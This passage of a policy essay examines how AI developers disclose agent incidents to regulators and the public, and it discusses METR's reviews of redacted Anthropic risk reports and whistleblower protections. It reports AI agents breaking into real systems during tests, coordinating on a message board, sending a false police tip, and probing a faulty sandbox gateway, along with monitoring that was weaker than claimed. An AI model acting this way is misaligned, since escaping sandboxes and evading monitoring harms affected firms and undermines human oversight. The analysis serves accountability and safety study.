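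The same investigation raised doubts about CAISI's independence. Two former officials, who asked not to be named, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a more formal arrangement in which three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both stories describe control moving towards the White House, but neither identifies an altered finding.

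Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to fund it better. The second argument has some force, because a centre with this budget can't do much whoever runs it. But an incident report often contains bad news about a company that has just signed an accord with the president. Developers and victims would have more reason to trust an office that could publish such news without asking the White House. For now the centre isn't publishing its test results, so outsiders can't check whether politics affects them.

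A regulator needs legal powers as well as staff to act on a report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but sets no deadline for a response and gives the office no power to stop a test. Under Article 73, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report and notify the Commission immediately. The Federal Aviation Administration had no such duty to respond when it received TWA's warning in 1970.

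The AI Office is so far the only one of these bodies known to have challenged a developer's report on one of the 2026 break-ins. It can demand documents and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Those powers are a serious threat to a developer with a product to sell, but they are less useful against a research prototype used only inside the developer's laboratory, because there is nothing on the market to withdraw.

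## What selective disclosure does to public trust

Most people will never see what an AI developer tells a regulator. They have to judge the company by what it publishes, what journalists discover, and what outsiders with better access are allowed to repeat.

Trust in a company is a belief about its trustworthiness, and that belief can be wrong. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that we should aim for well-placed trust, not simply more trust. Suppose a hospital thinks an AI agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging its records in a given year. The developer then publishes an account of an escape, and the hospital raises its estimate to one in a hundred. The hospital now trusts the developer less, but if the new estimate is closer to the truth, its trust is better placed. A developer that cared only about how much people trusted it would not have published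 the account.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contained several such admissions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company admitted that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that unmonitored, unrestricted agents had had access to sensitive resources. A reader could reasonably think worse of Anthropic's procedures but credit it for candour, though that credit is justified only if the company isn't leaving out something worse.

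### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument, which economists call unravelling, that companies will reveal nearly everything without any law requiring it. Suppose five developers had 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 agent escapes in the past year. Customers know that each developer has counted its own escapes, but they don't know the counts. They assume that any silent developer has the average count of all the silent ones.

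| Counts of the silent developers | Average | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | The developers with 0 and 2 |
| 4, 6, 8 | 6 | The developer with 4 |
| 6, 8 | 7 | The developer with 6 |
| 8 | 8 | Nobody |

Each developer that publishes makes the remaining silent ones look worse, until only the developer with eight escapes has nothing to gain by publishing. Customers can then work out its count too. If real audiences reasoned this way, selective disclosure would do little damage to public knowledge, because people would interpret silence correctly.

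The argument holds only if customers know that the company has the facts, can trust a published count, and draw the right conclusion from silence. Publishing also must not harm the company in any way beyond the bad news itself, a condition AI developers rarely meet. A candid account can help a plaintiff, a competitor or an attacker, so even a company with a good record may have reasons to say little. Companies with bad records can then stay silent and attract less suspicion.

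### When silence works

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can withhold bad news when the audience can't tell whether they have anything to disclose. This would happen in the example if there were five more developers, with the same average of four escapes each, that didn't monitor their agents well enough to know their own counts. Those five would be silent because they had nothing to report, and the audience couldn't distinguish them from the developers with six and eight escapes if those two stayed silent as well. The seven silent companies would have had 34 escapes in total, or about 4.9 each, so the developers with six and eight would both look better than they are and have no reason to publish.

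This fits AI incidents well. Anthropic took at least two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a developer that has announced no incidents may have had none, may be hiding them, or may not know about them. Dye's result also suggests that developers have an incentive not to look, because a company that never searches its logs can truthfully say that it knows of no escapes.

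A company can reduce the ambiguity by publishing how thoroughly it searched for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts of model activity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's account and a Claude model's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, but a statement that the company searched and found no other such incidents is much more informative than silence.

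People can also misjudge silence when they know that someone is hiding something. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number, in half-steps. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. The players repeated the game for 45 rounds with changing partners.

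Senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. If unravelling had worked, senders would have revealed every number except 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 after any silence. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so they were right to think that withholding low numbers would benefit them. Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round.

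The public seldom gets feedback like that on AI incidents. If a developer successfully hides an escape, nobody later tells its customers what they should have guessed. The experiment probably understates how effective silence is in real life, since its players at least knew that a number existed.

Film studios provide similar evidence from outside the laboratory. They sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before release, usually because they expect bad reviews. In a study of 1,303 widely released films, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) found that withholding a film from critics raised its American box-office revenue by 20 to 30% compared with similar films. The effect did not appear in foreign markets or DVD sales, perhaps because reviews were available by then. Filmgoers who misread a studio's silence lose only the price of a ticket. A hospital choosing an AI agent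 would presumably take more care, but it would also have far less information.

### What happens to organisations that confess

Crisis communication researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own bad news before someone else does. In an experiment published in 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen had people read about a company's crisis. Participants rated the company as more credible if it had broken the news itself than if another party had. Those who found the company more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe.

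An eye-tracking study by An-Sofie Claeys, Verolien Cauberghe and Mario Pandelaere (2016) found that people paid less attention to bad press about a company that had already disclosed the problem. This gives companies a reason to speak first, but it doesn't mean the public ends up better informed. A developer could publish a mild account early and benefit when readers skip the fuller one. OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face left out the agents' message board, and many people who read it in July probably never opened the technical report in August. Participants in experiments like this one react to an invented company over a few minutes, so the results are weak evidence of how trust changes when more facts emerge over several months.

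Surveys of real data breach victims suggest that notifying customers drives away fewer of them than companies may fear. In a RAND survey published in 2016, about a quarter of American adults recalled being notified of a breach in the previous year. Only 11% of those people had stopped dealing with the company, and 77% were highly satisfied with its response. But customers may stay because they have no good alternative, and the survey did not compare them with customers of companies that had kept breaches quiet.

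The best-known longer-term evidence comes from medicine. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when it judged its care at fault. It defended itself when it judged the care reasonable. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims from before the programme and after its full introduction, using records from 1995 to 2007.

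| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs fell by about 59%. Lawsuits did not surge as feared, which is important evidence against the usual legal argument for silence.

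The study can't show that candour caused the improvement, because it had no comparison hospital and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. One of the researchers, Richard Boothman, also ran the programme. The health system employed its own doctors and had its own insurance company, so it could admit fault and pay without anyone else's agreement. A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) measured four Massachusetts hospitals that introduced similar programmes against comparison hospitals. Some of the four saw better trends in new claims and legal costs, and none saw their liability get worse. This more modest result is probably a better guide to what other organisations can expect.

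Neither study measured trust. Patients may have sued less because they had already been paid, and an apology without the money might have achieved little. The parallel with AI developers applies mainly to notifying outsiders affected by an incident. A firm whose records an AI agent has copied resembles an injured patient, and the developer can offer it some remedy. Most of the public has suffered no particular harm and will be offered nothing.

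### Letting an outsider read the withheld facts

Sometimes a developer has a good reason to keep a fact secret, but the public can reasonably suspect its motives. One way to handle this is verified redaction, in which an outsider reads the withheld material and states publicly whether it changes the conclusion. The outsider can be a regulator or an auditor, but for frontier AI it has most often been METR, the evaluation group that helped investigate OpenAI's agents.

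By October 2025, METR had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which it used for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR now puts a short redaction statement at the top of its reviews. In the statement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes.

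A statement like that is useful, but readers have to trust METR instead of the company. They learn more about the reviewer when its verdict is unwelcome. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that the summary of the results had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reviewer that wanted only to please Anthropic could have reported just its agreement.

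### What METR found in Anthropic's withheld evidence

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

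The withheld facts did not change the overall verdict, but they weakened one of the reasons for it. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and could not have known it. METR's review shows that this confidence was too high, but readers still can't tell by how much because they can't see the examples.

The second case is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which affects how soon its models might become dangerous. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3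 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

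The public evidence supports a wide range of estimates for the speed-up. One measure, based on Anthropic's benchmark scores, puts it at 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Readers can settle on roughly two if they trust METR, but otherwise they are left unsure whether there has been much acceleration.

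METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

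Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it gave readers a firm answer to a question the company was unsure about, and no outsider could have detected that uncertainty from the public text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended registration statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

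### Who checks the checker

Verified redaction deserves much confidence only if several conditions hold. One is that the outsider can publish a bad verdict. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review. It did not do so or redact anything, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, none of them to its conclusions. But a veto brings back the problem that Dye described, because if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed. The terms for the November assessment were better, because METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

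The outsider must also be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would prohibit many such relationships. METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it accepts free use of their models.

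The criticism that METR lacks authority is hard to answer, because METR needs an invitation to return, while a bank supervisor can return next year whether or not the bank liked the last report. METR published unwelcome findings in May, October and November, which is good evidence against the charge that it is a mouthpiece. Its criticisms are more believable than its reassurances, because criticism could keep it from being invited back.

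Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how AI might escape human control is at such an early stage that auditors have few standard claims to confirm. Cotra works at METR and was one of the investigators at OpenAI, but was writing in a personal capacity. An accountant can check a cash balance that a company has redacted, because accountants agree on what a cash balance is. But METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence on acceleration. When experts who have seen the evidence disagree about what it means, one reviewer's summary is a poor substitute for letting more experts see it.

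Some readers still accept redactions in order to get a report at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth accepting them for, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

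Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a reason for not publishing something does not justify refusing to show it privately to a committee that has to scrutinise the risks. This answers Anthropic's stated reason well, since members of parliament do not train rival models. Anthropic could object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely and that politicians would need expert help with evidence that puzzled METR, but neither objection would rule out a supervised reading by a few members and a technical adviser. That reading would give the public a second opinion from people Anthropic had not chosen.

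### The case for saying less, or saying it later

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts so that it could publish quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found the missing set, which included a fourth break-in from January.

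Outside investigators also make early mistakes. In the OpenAI case, METR first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. If METR had published a report after its first visit, it might have described a plan that never existed.

These examples support delaying explanations more than delaying news. Anthropic's announcement of three incidents was incomplete, but all three had happened, and other developers using the same test supplier could act on them immediately. Those developers would have lost more than a month if Anthropic had waited for the complete count. METR has suggested a similar division for independent investigations, according to The Decoder. Narrow first inquiries could establish the basic facts quickly, while investigators searching fully for causes would need to be able to rerun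 the models, interview staff and examine training data.

Publishing early can damage trust if the company later has to correct its count. A reader who is told of three incidents in July and four in September may suspect that the company was hiding one. Anthropic could have lowered that risk in July by stating exactly which transcripts it had searched and how likely the search was to miss an incident.

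Too many reports can also make people stop listening. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornado warnings and found that deaths and injuries were higher in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms went with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. The comparison with AI is loose, because people need to take shelter at once after a tornado warning, whereas most AI incident reports require no action from the public. But if developers announced every time an agent tried to open a forbidden web address, few people would still be reading the reports when an agent got into a hospital's computer systems.

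A company can also hide bad news in a mass of detail. In a second set of experiments, reported in *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report their numbers truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. A rule that required developers to publish everything could therefore leave the public with a worse understanding of incidents.

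Even simple, accurate numbers can mislead. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one for every 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one for every 120 million. Break-ins look about 2,500 times rarer in the second figure, mostly because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts from activities where a break-in was much less likely. A developer that wanted to reassure people would quote the second figure, and readers would need to know about the first to see why that was misleading.

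## How tiered disclosure affects whistleblowers

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger at work to someone who can act on it, or to the public. When a developer publishes an incomplete account of an incident, some of its employees know what is missing. Tiered disclosure can make whistleblowing easier by settling in advance who should receive which facts. It can also reduce the number of employees who know enough to object and make objecting riskier for those who do.

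### Two opposite effects

A written disclosure rule gives an employee something definite to report. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report breaches of law. If a developer decides case by case what to tell a regulator, an employee who thinks it said too little may have no breach to report. But if the law requires notice within 15 days, missing that deadline is a breach the employee can report. The employee can also see from the rule who should have received the facts and might want to know that they didn't arrive.

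Limiting who knows about an incident makes it less likely that someone will object. Suppose each employee who hears about an AI escape has an independent 2% chance of objecting to how the company handles it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If only ten know, it is about 18%. The gap may be smaller in practice, because employees influence one another and the ten closest to the incident probably understand it best. But those ten may include the people who made the mistake, who may be less willing to object.

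Giving an incident report to fewer people makes a leaker easier to find. If ten people received the report instead of 200, the company has only ten suspects. Differences between the versions given to each tier can narrow the search further. If only the directors' version gives the number of copied records, a news story with that number came from someone who had seen that version.

Omissions from incident reports are especially hard to notice, because an employee must know the facts and have read the report that left them out. California keeps these reports confidential, so an engineer who did not help write one may never learn what it contained.

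Tiers also affect whether an employee who discloses information is breaching confidence. If a company restricts a fact to one audience, an employee who shares it with another may be breaking a contract, and the employer can dismiss or sue them unless a law overrides that contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. This goes further than confidentiality because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The agreement also barred people from mentioning that it existed,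 so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days the company began releasing former employees from the agreements.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little protection because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to allow open criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publish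 confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The following month the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements could penalise staff for talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

OpenAI has since published its internal policy on raising concerns, and laws in California and the European Union now protect some AI employees who report problems. But both laws mainly protect reports to employers and authorities, while Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public. California's law would not clearly stop a company from making a departing employee promise never to criticise it in a newspaper.

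### An earlier warning left out of a report

Suppose the invented sandbox case happens in 2027, at a large developer listed on Nasdaq with offices in San Francisco and Dublin. In February an incident engineer warns that an agent has tried to get through the faulty gateway, and a manager closes the ticket without fixing the fault. In March another agent gets through and copies a firm's customer records. In May the developer reports the escape to California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office. Both reports give the correct discovery date, but neither mentions the February warning. The engineer helped collect the evidence, has read both reports, and thinks the omission misleads the regulators.

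Three sets of rules could protect the engineer: the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019); the employee section of California's SB 53, whose full text AGORA reproduces; and American securities law. Within American securities law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protect different people.

| | EU Whistleblower Directive | SB 53 | US securities law |
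|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants, former workers, shareholders and directors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Sarbanes-Oxley: mainly employees of listed companies. Dodd-Frank: people who have reported to the SEC |
| What they must reasonably believe | Someone has broken a covered EU law or defeated its purpose, or is very likely to | The developer's activities pose a catastrophic danger, or it has violated SB 53 | Someone has broken securities law (Sarbanes-Oxley also covers some other frauds) |
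| Who may receive the report | The employer, authorities and, under conditions, the public | Managers, covered colleagues who can investigate, California's Attorney General and federal authorities | Sarbanes-Oxley: managers, federal agencies and Congress. Dodd-Frank: the SEC |
| Response owed to the reporter | Receipt within 7 days, feedback within 3 months (up to 6 from an authority) | Monthly updates through a large developer's anonymous channel | None |

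The engineer first has to decide whether the omission breaks any rule. California's form has no question about earlier warnings, but SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The engineer could argue that a report on a faulty gateway is misleading if it omits that someone had already reported the fault. A court might disagree, but the law requires only that the engineer have reasonable cause to believe the report broke the rule.

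SB 53 protects employees who warn of a danger that reaches the law's catastrophic threshold, and it also protects employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself. The engineer would rely on the second protection. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law protects safety disclosures only if the danger reaches the threshold, which is correct for warnings about danger but not for reports of violations.

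The case is easier to make in Europe. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to report the chain of events that led to an incident, along with related near misses. The February attempt was both part of that chain and a near miss. The code is voluntary, but the Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules. The promise of fuller reports also gives employees a clearer basis for objecting to an incomplete one.

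### Telling someone inside the company

In San Francisco, the engineer can show the ticket and the report to a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously. The company must share these reports and its responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This improves on the usual arrangement, in which directors often hear about such problems only if executives tell them. But a warning that arrives just after a quarterly update could take almost three months to reach the board.

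Anonymity would protect the engineer only a little, because few people know about the February ticket. The engineer could also lose SB 53's protection by posting the complaint in a company-wide chat, since most readers would not be on the law's list of recipients.

SB 53 covers this engineer because responding to incidents is the engineer's job. It might not cover a colleague who trains models and happened to notice the agent in February. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. The colleague could still use an older state law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report breaches of law but not those who report dangers that are legal. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) nonetheless credits SB 53 with permitting and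 protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights in the workplace.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers an engineer in Dublin regardless of job title. It requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel and to keep secret the reporter's identity and any details that could reveal it. It also covers people who work for suppliers, which could matter a great deal in AI, because the test supplier Irregular knew about Gemini's break-ins before Google did.

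Employees who report suspected violations only inside their company can miss out on protection against retaliation under American securities law. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), a former vice-president said the company had fired him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation did not apply to him because he had not told the SEC. If an engineer complains only to a manager on 20 May and the company fires the engineer for it on 1 June, going to the SEC on 2 June would be too late for Dodd-Frank to cover that dismissal.

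Sarbanes-Oxley covers internal reports, but the engineer would have to file a complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days, by 28 November. Dodd-Frank gives employees years to sue and offers double back pay. An employee who knows this has a reason to go to the SEC before giving the company a chance to correct its report.

Neither securities law would help the engineer unless the problem also concerned investors, and an incomplete report to California does not by itself deceive shareholders. The engineer would be in a much stronger position if the company had given the same incomplete account in a quarterly filing.

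### Going to an authority

If the manager replies that the reports are adequate, the engineer in San Francisco can go to California's Attorney General, who runs a hotline for such complaints, or to a federal authority. SB 53's list of recipients does not include the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office received the incomplete report. Section 1102.5 covers reports of lawbreaking to any government agency, so telling the office is probably safe if the engineer reasonably believes that the omission was unlawful. An engineer who only thinks the report was unhelpful would be taking a risk.

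Confidentiality agreements are a weaker obstacle to whistleblowing than many employees may assume. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the listed recipients. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of law. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI.

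The engineer in Dublin can go to an authority without reporting internally first. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*) has extended the Directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Before then, people who told the AI Office about breaches did not automatically have legal protection against retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

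Some gaps remain. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide for potential whistleblowers before the August date, thought it unclear whether the Directive would cover risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This uncertainty is serious because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during internal tests. They also noted that the European Commission had found weaknesses in several countries' versions of the Directive, and that Ireland had not yet chosen an authority to receive disclosures about AI.

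The Directive overrides confidentiality agreements and trade secrecy only for facts the engineer reasonably considers necessary to reveal the breach. The February ticket and the two reports meet that test, but the commands the agent used to get through the gateway probably do not. The Directive does not override legal privilege, so if the company's lawyers wrote a memo about the ticket, the engineer can describe the ticket but may not be free to hand over the memo.

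Either engineer could use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to developers of general-purpose models. Officials can ask follow-up questions through its secure inbox without learning who the person is. According to eucrim, the AI Office decides within 14 working days whether it can handle a report. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the other two routes require a name.

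But the two engineers would have very different protection, even though they would be reporting the same omission to the same office. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive applies when EU law governs the working relationship, which it would in Dublin but normally not in San Francisco. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities as recipients of protected reports. The San Francisco engineer would therefore depend almost entirely on staying anonymous.

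### Going public

None of the American laws in the table protects the engineer for giving the ticket to a journalist. The Directive protects public disclosure in two situations. In one, the person has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. In the other, the person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

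Koivula and Koch's guide suggests that an unanswered report made "internally or externally" is enough to protect a whistleblower who then goes public, but under the Directive's text an internal report alone does not satisfy the first condition for going public. A reader who relied on the guide could disclose too early and lose protection.

A whistleblower can wait a long time for a response. If the Dublin engineer reports internally on 20 May, the company has until 27 May to acknowledge the report and until 27 August to respond. If the engineer then goes to an authority on 28 August, the authority has until 28 November to respond, or until late February 2028 in a justified case. Going straight to the authority on 20 May would shorten the wait to between three and six months. If agents were still running behind an open gateway, the engineer could probably argue that the danger was imminent.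 That argument becomes much harder once the company has fixed the gateway, because the remaining problem is a misleading report.

### Proving retaliation

These protections depend on who has to prove why a company punished someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies discriminating, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

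Under the Directive, if a person shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. SB 53 requires more of the employee, who must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley divides the burden of proof similarly.

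Older evidence from corporate fraud suggests that employees have good reason to worry about retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they were fired, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These cases were prominent, so the figure probably overstates the risk of an ordinary complaint to a manager.

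### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has considered national whistleblower protections for AI workers but had not enacted them by the autumn of 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026 LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no further action. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee still had competing versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

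The proposal would help most with dangers that are not yet illegal. It would protect an employee who reasonably believes that AI poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. The engineer could then report the February warning as evidence of a danger without first showing that the omission broke SB 53.

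The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to send retaliation disputes to private arbitration. The defence amendment would extend protection to contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have backed the bill and argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage reports to the government, including Congress.

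Even a good whistleblower law needs an official who can act on an employee's report. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) describes three proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with government power to block dangerous models. SB 53 already protects covered employees who go to a federal authority, so such a regulator would give the San Francisco engineer somewhere more useful to take the complaint.

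### Evidence on internal reporting

The best-known study of internal reporting channels found that companies whose staff used them more had less legal trouble later. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analyzed more than a million reports from over 900 listed American companies, using records from NAVEX, a large supplier of reporting hotlines. They compared the volume of reports with later lawsuits and government fines, controlling for differences such as company size. Their summary in *Harvard Business Review* said that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

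The study cannot show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws. Lawsuits and fines are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a company that succeeds in hiding its misconduct avoids both. Many hotline complaints concern pay, harassment or a difficult manager, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to an engineer who has noticed an AI agent probing a gateway.

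The study weakens the assumption that a company with few hotline reports has few problems. If an AI developer's directors receive no reports in a quarter, they should ask whether employees know about the channel and trust it before taking that as a good sign.

Stubben and Welch also reported that managers were about 48% more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones. People may pass on a second-hand story only when it seems serious, whereas many first-hand complaints are personal grievances that are hard to prove. If the same is true at AI companies, tight need-to-know limits also prevent some useful second-hand reports. The responders can still report what they saw, but a colleague two teams away who might have recognised the February warning as part of a pattern never hears about it.

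## What attackers gain from disclosure

An engineer who gave a journalist the February ticket would reveal that the developer failed to act on a warning. Including the commands the agent typed might also help someone break into another company that uses the same gateway. Only some facts about an incident carry that risk, though developers often cite it as a reason to say little.

### Sorting the facts

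The facts in the invented sandbox case differ greatly in their use to an attacker:

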